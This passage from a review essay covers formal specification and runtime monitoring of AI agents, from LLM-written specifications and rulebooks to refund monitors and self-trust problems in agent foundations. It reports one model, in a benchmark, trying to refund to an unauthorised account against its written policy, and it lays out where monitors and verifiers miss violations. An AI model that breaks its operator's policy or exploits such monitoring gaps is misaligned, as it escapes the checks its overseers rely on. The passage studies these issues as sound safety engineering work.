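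They also tried PDDL 2.1, an extension with durations and numerical quantities such as fuel. Over 90 per cent of the two stronger models' files passed every automatic check, which included finding a valid plan. Yet only 7 to 13 per cent of GPT-5.5's files and 22 to 25 per cent of Opus 4.7's matched the reference file. A mismatched file may minimise the wrong quantity, or it may describe the same task in another way. Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for these domains, so the experiment does not show how many of the mismatched files were wrong.

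One of the automatic checks was a critic, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini in the main experiments) that compared the file with the English description. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with the critic on 13. It had rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. Repair based on such feedback can make files worse. In one group of domains, 67 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's files matched the reference before repair and 57 per cent matched it afterwards.

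All these tests supply a correct domain file, and the English descriptions are close in structure to the files the model has to write. An engineer using the method in the factory yard would first have to write a domain file listing the objects and actions that matter there.

### Too weak or too strong

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) grades specifications without comparing them to a reference. For each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, a language model writes a precondition defining the valid inputs and a postcondition defining the correct outputs. Both are logical statements for Verus, a program verifier, and ordinarily can't be run. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to compile them into programs that accept or reject a concrete case.

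The paper explains the test with a simple problem. Given a sorted list and a number k, the task is to find the first position of k, counting from 0, or answer −1 if k is absent. Each kind of test case exposes a different fault.

| Test case | Right verdict | Faulty specification that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Input 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accept | The precondition requires every number to exceed the one before (too strong) |
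| Input 3, 2, 3 | reject | The precondition checks only the length of the list (too weak) |
| Answer −1 for k = 24 in the first list | accept | The postcondition allows only positions in the list (too strong) |
| Answer 3 for k = 20 in the first list | reject | The postcondition allows any position where k occurs (too weak) |

A verifier may certify a program that gives wrong answers if the postcondition is too weak, and it will reject a correct program if the postcondition is too strong.

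The test cases include the contest's own and "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's solutions, which exposed faults that the official tests missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. The other frontier models did so for 51.1 to 57.8 per cent and the open-source models for 21.5 to 25.5 per cent. Models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. The scores are probably too high, since they fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added tests. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

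The same method works for agents if the test cases are traces. Take the rule that the vehicle must stop at a stop sign before it enters the junction, and consider a single trip. The formula ◇*stop* is too weak, because it accepts a trip in which the vehicle enters first and stops afterwards. The formula ¬*enter* U *stop* is too strong. It rejects a harmless trip in which the vehicle turns round before the junction, and so neither stops nor enters. The formula

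(¬*enter* U *stop*) ∨ □¬*enter*

gives the right verdict on both.

An agent's assumptions about its environment serve as the precondition. Like the precondition that rejects repeated numbers, the assumption □¬*stray*, that people enter the lane only at the marked crossing, is too strong, because people also enter it elsewhere. The published text of a contest problem specifies which inputs are valid, but the yard has no such text, so somebody has to collect examples of what people do there.

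### Who decides which traces are acceptable?

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argued in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Intent here means the user's requirements, not the agent's own intentions. He proposes translating these requirements into checkable statements, from a few tests to a full specification, and using small, concrete questions to find out whether the translation is right.

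The owner's rule that a delivery must follow every order shows how this could work. The formula □(*order* → ◇*deliver*) is true of a trace with two orders followed by a single delivery, since that delivery comes after both. Another reading numbers each order and requires a delivery with the same number. A model checker can search for a trace that satisfies one reading and violates the other. The engineer can then ask the owner, "Two orders come in and one delivery goes out. Is that all right?" The owner can answer without reading any logic. But the question arises only if a person or a language model has proposed both readings, so no question about contact lenses will come up if no candidate formula mentions them.

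A requirement may also lack the information that a formula needs. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One speaker, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, had given people and language-model agents the same task, which was to design search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed specifications, but they fixed details too early and let the meaning of terms drift. The human designers kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalised it. The results are preliminary and the summary gives no figures, but they suggest that writing a specification partly involves deciding what one wants, which a translator cannot do for the owner.

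The seminar's participants found that they disagreed on what a specification is. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, while others counted nearly every software artefact, including code. They also found that the field has no shared definitions of what makes a specification good and that it seldom teaches validation. Validation means checking a formal model against the real world or against what people have in mind. It takes a lot of work, and Pamela Zave reported that 62 per cent of the code in her formal model of computer networks is there only for validation.

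Most of the proposed remedies are tools. In temporal logic sketching, an engineer writes part of a formula, leaves the difficult part blank and supplies examples of good and bad traces, which an algorithm uses to fill in the blank. In an experiment with 181 participants, Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin found that formulas with fewer negations and operators were among the easiest to understand. The seminar's group on language models wanted the models to generate and explain specifications, but firmly rejected using them for verification. The error rates of the critic and the judge support that position.

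Translating what people want into a formal specification requires better tools, and people who have time to answer questions and know the yard well enough to answer them correctly. None of this requires a new definition of what it means for a formula to be satisfied.

### When requirements conflict

A perfect translation can still produce a specification that no trace satisfies. In Harel and colleagues' example of an urgent delivery, the chemical plant's owner would let the vehicle run a stop sign and the manufacturer would not. Suppose a full stop would let a long convoy of lorries go first and make the delivery three minutes late. The vehicle has four options.

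| Option | People hit | Speed at the sign (m/s) | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| *halt*: stop and let the convoy pass | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *creep*: slow down and cross ahead of the convoy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *rush*: cross at full speed | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| *crash*: cross at full speed and hit someone | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All four violate the specification "hit nobody, stop at the sign and arrive on time," and a specification that is only true or false cannot rank them.

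Quantitative satisfaction gives each run a number instead of a true-or-false verdict. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas measure how much a run would have to change to alter a formula's truth value. If the vehicle must always stay at least 2 metres from people and its closest approach is 2.4 metres, the value is 0.4. If its closest approach is 0.5 metres, the value is −1.5, where the minus sign marks a violation. In the usual calculation, the value of "always" is the smallest margin during the run, the value of "eventually" is the largest, and the value of a conjunction is the smaller of its two parts' values.

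The last rule causes trouble when the requirements have different units. Suppose one run keeps 2.4 metres away but arrives three minutes late, and another arrives on time but passes someone at half a metre. If the engineer measures lateness in minutes, the first run scores −3 and the second −1.5, so the second ranks higher. If the engineer uses hours, the first run scores −0.05 and ranks higher. The choice of unit therefore determines how lateness is weighed against danger, perhaps without anyone noticing.

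Censi, Slutsky, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues introduced rulebooks for driverless cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function that gives each run a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better. Scores are compared only within the same rule, so a violation measured in metres never has to be compared with one measured in minutes.

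Suppose everyone at the plant agrees that the rule against hitting people ranks above the rules about the stop sign and lateness, but they don't agree on which of those two ranks higher. *Halt* is then better than *crash*, because its lateness counts for less than the collision. *Creep* is better than *rush*, because it crosses the line more slowly and is otherwise equal. But *halt* and *creep* are incomparable, because *halt* does worse on lateness, *creep* does worse on the stop sign, and they do equally well on the only higher rule. The rulebook therefore eliminates *crash* and *rush*, which nobody wants, and leaves *halt* and *creep*, which people disagree about.

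Somebody must add a priority to choose between these. The vehicle halts if the sign ranks above lateness and creeps if lateness ranks above the sign. Adding a priority between two rules never reverses the rulebook's existing preferences, so the parties can agree on the easy cases first. They could also split lateness into two rules, ranking lateness for emergency orders above the sign and lateness for ordinary orders below it. The vehicle would then creep when carrying an antidote and halt when carrying office supplies.

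Weights are a simpler alternative, but they allow any violation to outweigh any other. If a collision adds 1,000 penalty points and each minute of lateness adds one, a vehicle that minimises the total would hit someone to avoid arriving 1,001 minutes late. Strict priorities prevent this, but if the top rule measures the probability of a collision, the best run is always to stay in the bay, where that probability is zero. The engineer therefore has to count only the risk above what the owner accepts, such as the 10 per cent per season in the earlier example, and somebody has to choose that limit.

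A rulebook changes a specification from a set of acceptable runs to an ordering of runs. That theory has existed since 2019. The plant lacks a decision between the owner and the manufacturer, though traffic law may already have made it for them.

### Words without a fixed meaning

Both the stop-sign formula and the rulebook rely on conditions that an instrument can measure, such as speed. People also give instructions like "don't cross a busy junction". This can be written as □(*busy* → ¬*cross*), and the only difficulty is defining *busy*. Until recently an engineer had to define such a word before a program could use it. Now a language model can judge from the scene whether a junction is busy, or write a small program that does so. Barke and Murali write that predicates such as *busy* have become "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". They find no general formal account of how such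 predicates depend on context, how reliable they are, or what follows from them.

Their example of context is the word "busy", which means one thing during the morning rush and another at 2 a.m., and may mean different things in a city and a small town. An engineer can add the time and place to the predicate, as in *busy*(*junction*, *time*, *place*), which is still ordinary logic. But the list of relevant circumstances is open-ended, since fog or a visiting school class might also matter. Barke and Murali suggest several other treatments, including probabilities, degrees of confidence, and rules that new evidence can overturn. They know of no framework that combines them.

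How to treat reliability depends on whether the question has a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a person is ahead, so a wrong verdict is a sensor error, and probabilistic model checking can include the rate of such errors, as it did for the people the vehicle's sensors miss. There may be no right answer to whether something is *busy*. If three supervisors disagree about the same picture, nobody can measure the model's error rate until the supervisors agree on a definition.

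A score of 0.7 for *busy* is therefore ambiguous. It might mean that the model is unsure how many lorries there are, that 70 per cent of people would call the junction busy, or that the junction is busy to a degree of 0.7. The meaning affects how scores are combined. Suppose *slippery* scores 0.6, and the vehicle must wait if the score for "busy and slippery" exceeds 0.5. If the scores are independent probabilities, the combined score is 0.42 and the vehicle goes. If they are degrees of truth, the usual rule takes the smaller, 0.6, and the vehicle waits. Both calculations follow established theories, but neither theory determines which calculation fits the owner's sentence.

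Entailments between terms cause trouble even when each verdict seems reasonable. Suppose one rule requires the vehicle to wait for a marshal at a busy junction, and another requires it to drive on at a quiet one. A model that judges the two terms separately may judge a junction to be both busy and quiet, so that the vehicle cannot obey both rules, or neither, so that neither rule applies. The engineer can prevent this by defining *quiet* as ¬*busy*. But a long specification written by several people might also contain "crowded", "hectic" and "rush hour", which are more loosely related. Barke and Murali want to be able to record that a busy intersection implies yielding before a turn, or that rotten food is incompatible with safe food. Some of these links would always hold and others only usually. They know of no well-developed formal basis for recording them, and describe stand-alone solvers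 for theories of such links as unexplored.

Barke and Murali want new work to reuse Cyc, a long-running project that encoded common sense as axioms, and description logics, which are logics for defining concepts. In some description logics, a program can always decide what follows from the definitions. Once an engineer has listed the strict links, a synthesis program can already take them as assumptions and report whether the rules are still realizable.

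Another approach avoids defining the word. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Matthew Dwyer described training a model to generate varied, realistic inputs that fit a phrase in a requirement with high probability. For the vehicle, these might be pictures of busy junctions. An engineer then runs the system on the generated inputs and checks its behaviour against an ordinary formal postcondition. This gives test results, not a proof, and they depend on whether the training data matched what the owner means by the phrase.

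Of the three difficulties, vague language is the strongest case for new theory. A logic that combined context, uncertain verdicts and loose entailments would be useful, and nobody seems to have one. It might turn out to be a combination of existing logics, since no one has yet produced two systems that those logics cannot distinguish. Even with such a logic, the supervisors would have to agree on which junctions count as busy.

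## How well have these methods worked on agents built from language models?

Engineers who have a specification for a language-model agent can check its plan before it starts or use a runtime monitor to check each action as it works. Of the 38 studies in a systematic review by Dantas and colleagues, 15 check before execution and 8 during it, and the reviewers consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach. Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no complete plan to check in advance.

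The review is a useful but incomplete sample of the field. The reviewers searched six databases in May 2026, screened the titles and abstracts of 71 papers, read 47 in full and kept 38. Six of those are surveys or general designs for agents and contain no method of specification or checking. One person made the selection. In September, three of the reviewers repeated the search as a test. They agreed on 32 of the 37 records it returned, but found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, 10 of which were available in May.

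The reviewers rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medicine. They started each rating at High and lowered it one level for each of four weaknesses: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too few studies or tasks. Seven claims were rated Very Low, the lowest rating, which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain. Two claims were rated Moderate. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The other is that over 90 per cent of language models' translations into LTL are grammatically well formed, though this is weak evidence that they have the right meaning. The ratings are, if anything, generous, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational evidence at Low.

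### How a runtime monitor works

Suppose a shop's agent answers customers and may issue a refund only after the warehouse has recorded that the goods came back. Because the agent acts by calling software tools, a monitor placed between the language model and the tools can read every call before the tool runs.

The monitor turns each call and each result into an event. A warehouse reply that the goods for order 17 have arrived, for example, becomes *returned* for that order. As with a user's approval of a payment, this event has to come from a trusted source, which rules out the customer's message and the model's own summary. The events so far form a trace. When the language model proposes a new call, the monitor adds it provisionally to the trace and checks whether the longer trace violates the rule. For each order, the rule is

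(¬*refund* U *returned*) ∨ □¬*refund*

This has the same form as the rule that an agent may delete only what it has shown it owns. For each order, the monitor has to store only whether the warehouse has recorded the return.

| Step | Proposed call | Return recorded beforehand? | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 17 | no | allow |
| 2 | Refund order 17 | no | block, and tell the agent what is missing |
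| 3 | Ask the warehouse about order 17 | no (its reply confirms the return) | allow |
| 4 | Refund order 17 | yes | allow |
| 5 | Refund order 17 again | yes | allow |

At step 2 the monitor could have ended the run or asked a member of staff. Instead it sent the model an explanation, and the model planned again. Step 5 shows a mistake in the rule, which requires a return before the first refund but doesn't limit the number of refunds. The engineer has to add a second rule that allows at most one refund per order.

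A monitor that only blocks calls can enforce safety properties but not □(*returned* → ◇*refund*), which requires that every return eventually be followed by a refund. An agent that keeps apologising and never pays makes no call that the monitor could block. If refunds had a deadline, the monitor could detect a late one and issue it itself, but somebody would have to program that response by hand.

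### Rules triggered by events

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such monitors. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response if they hold. In the paper's first example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action, or have the language model reconsider. The refund rule fits this pattern, with "no return recorded" as its condition. However, someone must still write the program that evaluates the condition, and the temporal part of the rule appears only in that program.

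In tests, AgentSpec's rules prevented unsafe executions in over 90 per cent of cases on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark for agents that run code. They also eliminated the hazardous actions in ten categories of household task for simulated robots, and kept a driving system within the law in every scenario tested. Each check took milliseconds. The safety figures measure only violations, so an agent that did nothing would score 100 per cent.

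Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's model o1 write the rules. For the household robots, about 96 per cent of what its rules flagged was hazardous (precision), and they caught 71 per cent of the hazards (recall). In driving, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

### Generating a different call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of calls. Agent-C can express the rule that an agent must identify a customer before it reads an order. The rule also requires that the earlier call succeeded and that the customer it found owns the order. Checking these conditions requires comparing values from different calls and consulting the shop's records, so Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can refer to individual objects and their properties. An SMT solver,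 a program that decides whether such formulas can be satisfied, then checks whether the trace would still comply with the rule after the proposed call.

If a call would not comply, Agent-C has the model generate another. A language model assigns probabilities to many continuations, and a less probable one may comply. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can go back and replace a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities, so with their models it requests the whole call again. For instance, when the model tries to read an order too early, Agent-C steers it towards identifying the customer first.

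The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline under written policies. Conformance with the policies rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Utility, the share of tasks completed successfully and in compliance, rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Utility rose more for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. On the shop tasks, it was 25.5 per cent without a monitor, 37.4 per cent with AgentSpec and 53.3 per cent with Agent-C.

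The 100 per cent follows from the design, because calls that violate the formula never reach a tool. The rise in utility is better evidence, since blocking calls could easily have reduced it. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to an account that the customer had not paid from, although its written instructions forbade this.

Conformance also depends on how well the formula captures the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it does not check that the card already exists, so another part of the system, such as the refund tool, has to do that.

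### Warning before a violation

Checking the run so far is early enough to stop a refund, because the monitor can block the payment. It may be too late in an example from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), where a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes outside the kitchen, the robot has broken no rule, but it may be too far away to get back in time.

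ProbGuard estimates the risk in advance. It takes the propositions from the rule (the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, the time is up) and treats each possible combination as a state. It then records the agent's trial runs and counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, the stove came on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, which gives a probability of about 17 per cent. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every step that the engineer considers possible, so that a rare step isn't treated as impossible.

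The result is a Markov chain. While the agent works, ProbGuard runs a PCTL query in PRISM to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's instructions. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun tested both responses on household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

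| Response | Threshold | Unsafe (%) | Completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completes only a tenth of its tasks. Warnings remove about two-thirds of the unsafe behaviour, and the agent still completes 47.7 per cent of its tasks. That is 80.4 per cent of the unmonitored agent's completion rate, though Dantas and colleagues give 80.4 per cent as the completion rate itself.

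ProbGuard's often-quoted warning times come from a driving system that uses neural networks and handwritten rules but no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. Its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised an alarm in every safe run.

The statistical guarantee does not cover these experiments. For the household agent, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but the experiment used only 30 per task. The chain also describes how the agent behaved before ProbGuard began to intervene. A warning is meant to change that behaviour, but ProbGuard does not update the chain afterwards.

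### Blocking actions and completing tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes for whole tasks, using two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs on τ-bench. In the simplest of three designs, the model called the tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as planner and verifier under separate prompts. The verifier could reject a call and explain why, and the model had up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the third call ran anyway. The third design added the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt.

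This verifier is a language model that reads text, whereas Agent-C uses formal checks. A separate program audited each finished run for violations. A task counted as a safe success only if the run ended with the right changes to the records and had no violations.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier (%) | Safe successes, no verifier (%) | Completed, verifier with rules (%) | Safe successes, verifier with rules (%) |
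|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

In the shop, the verifier intercepted 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant calls, but almost no task ended both safe and correct. The agents reached other unsafe outcomes. Across the two designs with a verifier, the share of tasks that ended both safe and correct exceeded 5 per cent in only one of eight settings, at 5.3 per cent.

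The safe success rate (SSR) was no lower with a verifier than without one in any setting, so the table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR". The rate was between 0 and 2.6 per cent without a verifier, and adding one didn't raise it much. The verifier also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

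Part of the gap arises because one figure counts calls and the other counts tasks, and a task ends without a violation only if the verifier catches every attempt. But this cannot explain the whole gap. If an agent attempted ten violations in a task and the verifier caught each with probability 0.94, more than half of such tasks would still end without a violation. The audit probably found many violations that the verifier did not recognise. Sah and colleagues concede that a verifier reading text has trouble telling where the data in a call came from.

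Rejections sometimes worked as intended. In one run the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. After the verifier rejected the change, the agent asked for the customer's details and completed the task safely. More often the agent did not recover. In each of 28 runs, it reached the limit of three attempts and the verifier rejected all three for the same reason, so more attempts would probably not have helped. Sah and colleagues conclude that the models were poor at finding a permitted alternative.

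Agent-C's results on the same benchmark look very different. The use of different models is one reason, but Qwen3-32B is not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, and Agent-C doubled Qwen3-32B's utility in the shop. The two systems also check calls differently, and their evaluations define a violation differently. Separating these causes would require running both monitors on the same models and auditing the runs in the same way.

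Dantas and colleagues searched for further evidence until the end of August 2026 and report no independent replication of the exact figures. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of its tasks while respecting every safety constraint, even though no monitor was blocking its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety substantially narrowed the gap. All the models in the AgentSpec, Agent-C, ProbGuard and verifier experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may follow policies better unaided and recover better when a monitor blocks their actions.

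### Where the failures came from

Existing logics could express nearly all the rules in these experiments. LTL covers the refund rule, first-order logic covers comparisons between calls, and PCTL covers the risk of leaving a stove on. Barke and Murali pair many other requirements with known formalisms, such as spending limits with logics that can count, and single-use confirmation codes with session types, which describe permitted sequences of messages. For requirements on an agent's beliefs, such as that the justification for an irreversible action must follow from the agent's earlier plans, they suggest epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, but mark this use as partly speculative.

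The violations that the language-model verifier missed would not need a new logic either. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool result contains. If *received* means that a tool has supplied the identifier and *use* means that a call contains it, the rule is

(¬*use* U *received*) ∨ □¬*use*

which is the refund rule with different events. The monitor has to track each identifier separately, but that is a matter of bookkeeping.

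Other failures came from rules missing from the specification, which a better logic would not have supplied. The refund rule allowed a second payment, and o1's rules did not cover some hazards. Sah and colleagues also wrote their verifier's rules by hand, and acknowledge that these may omit unusual cases.

A third kind of failure occurred because the monitor checked only single actions. A safe success requires □¬*violation* ∧ ◇*done*, and blocking calls enforces only the first half. Suppose the agent closes the file on order 17 before it asks the warehouse, and the warehouse can't record returns on closed files. No rule forbids closing a file, so the monitor allows it. The return then never appears in the records, so the monitor blocks the refund forever, even though each of its decisions is correct.

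The monitor could prevent this by using a concept from reactive synthesis and allowing a call only if the agent could still complete the task within the rules afterward. Customers may never send the goods back, so the agent would sometimes have to settle for a best effort. The engineer would need a model of what every tool does, which is feasible for a shop with a dozen tools but much harder for an agent that browses the web. Dantas and colleagues found no system that plans a compliant way to finish a task after a violation. Agent-C comes closest, but it replaces only one call at a time. Systems that verify whole plans have handled only 5 to 30 actions.

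Two of the studies in the review check groups of agents by merging them into a single automaton, as if one program controlled them all. But language-model agents do not see each other's reasoning, so an ATL check of what a group can bring about would face a problem known to be undecidable when agents have partial views and full memory.

The benchmarks also favour existing theory. τ-bench gives the agent a fixed list of tools and a written policy, so an engineer can name every event in advance. RedCode-Exec is more open, because an agent that writes code can do almost anything the computer allows. It was the only one of AgentSpec's three tests in which handwritten rules let some unsafe actions through. The tests differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but success on τ-bench is weak evidence that these methods would work on an agent whose possible actions nobody can list.

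## Does an agent that is part of its own environment need a different theory?

The synthesis game separates the environment, which sets p, from the vehicle, which sets g, and neither can alter how the other works. An agent that writes and runs code may break this separation, because its instructions and memory can be stored on the same computer as the files it works on.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that no real agent fits the division between agent and environment. They wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy has no such fixed channels, and she cannot store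 an exact model of her world because she is smaller than it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can reason about herself, change herself and break.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical model of agents like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot run on any computer, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

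Research on agents like Emmy is known as agent foundations. Its aim, according to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, is agents that "behave as intended even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Engineers working on open environments want much the same thing, but agent foundations starts from the question of what good reasoning is.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose the delivery vehicle takes an action a only if it finds a proof of safe(a), the statement that a meets the specification. It writes its proofs in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules. A new version of its software also acts only when it finds such a proof, but it runs faster, so it will find proofs and take actions that the old version cannot predict. Before installing it, the old version looks for a proof that everything the new version does will be safe.

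Write Prov(P) for "T proves P". The new version takes a only if Prov(safe(a)) is true, so the old version needs to prove, for every action a,

Prov(safe(a)) → safe(a)

Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves Prov(P) → P, the claim that P is true if T proves it, then T proves P. The old version can therefore establish that claim only for actions that T already proves safe. It would need a separate proof for each action in advance, which defeats the purpose of handing over to a more capable successor. If T proved the claim for every statement P, it would do so for 0 = 1, and would then prove 0 = 1.

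Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves Prov(P) → P, and add ¬P to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬Prov(P), the statement that T does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because T would prove P if adding ¬P led to a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent, so T proves P.

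Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 draft on tiling agents, which approve successors with a design like their own. One way around it is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. An agent whose theory includes the axiom "whatever T proves is true" can trust a successor that uses T. But that successor can trust only agents with still weaker theories, and a finite chain of such theories eventually runs out. Dropping the demand for proof can lead to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Agents that trust their future selves without reason may put off a task forever, each expecting a later one to do it. Every version of the vehicle would then leave the delivery to the next, and □◇*deliver* would fail.

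Engineers rarely meet this obstacle because they are outside the vehicle and can use a stronger theory than it does. Even a vehicle that updates itself can avoid the obstacle by requiring a proof that the new code satisfies □(*go* → Bel *clear*), which is a statement about one program and not about whether T can be trusted. The program that checks these proofs has to stay fixed, because the obstacle returns if an update may replace the checker with an equally strong one. In practice, the agent should therefore have a small part that it cannot rewrite, which means it can never improve that part.

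Löb's theorem also affects agents that reason about their own choices. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own program can take either five dollars or ten. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so pays more than taking the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose T proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.
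2. P is then true. The first half holds, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent does not take the ten.
3. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves Prov(P) → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent used a logical implication to represent what would happen if it acted differently. The specification that a single straying person made vacuous had the same flaw. A synthesis program avoids it by trying both values of g under the rules of the game, without ever predicting its own choice. The causal models that Ward and colleagues used to define intention also avoid it, because they set the decision directly. The result matters to someone designing an agent that proves theorems about its own code, but it does not change how an engineer should write a specification.

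### Uncertainty about logic

Whether a model of the yard with 10³⁴ arrangements satisfies □¬*hit* is already fixed, and no observation of the yard would change the answer. Nobody has time to compute it, but an engineer might reasonably be 95 per cent sure that it does. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this partial confidence, because a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

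The paper replaces coherence with a weaker standard, which it explains using a stock market analogy. Every sentence of a formal language is a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and these prices are its probabilities. A deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes a growing list of proved sentences. Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices.

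Every assignment of true and false that fits the sentences proved so far gives a value for a trader's holdings on a given day. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader whose daily strategy can be computed in polynomial time exploits the market.

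Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose 50 cents on each share. After that, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and the market fails the criterion.

A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "this sentence costs less than 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, they would profit at any price. The definition therefore requires their orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can always meet the criterion. Their algorithm merges the traders into one, admitting more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the merged trader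 cannot profit.

A reasoner that meets the criterion learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. It also comes to trust its own future beliefs, and to believe that the theory used for the proofs is consistent. This avoids part of the Löbian obstacle, since the reasoner can be nearly certain of something it cannot prove. But the algorithm forms beliefs and does not choose actions.

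As a theory of belief, logical induction passes the test for a new foundation. One reasoner might assign a probability of 10 per cent to a 7 at every late digit of π, and another might assign 90 per cent. Both are incoherent under ordinary probability theory, which allows only 0 or 1 for each digit. The logical induction criterion rules out the second reasoner but can allow the first.

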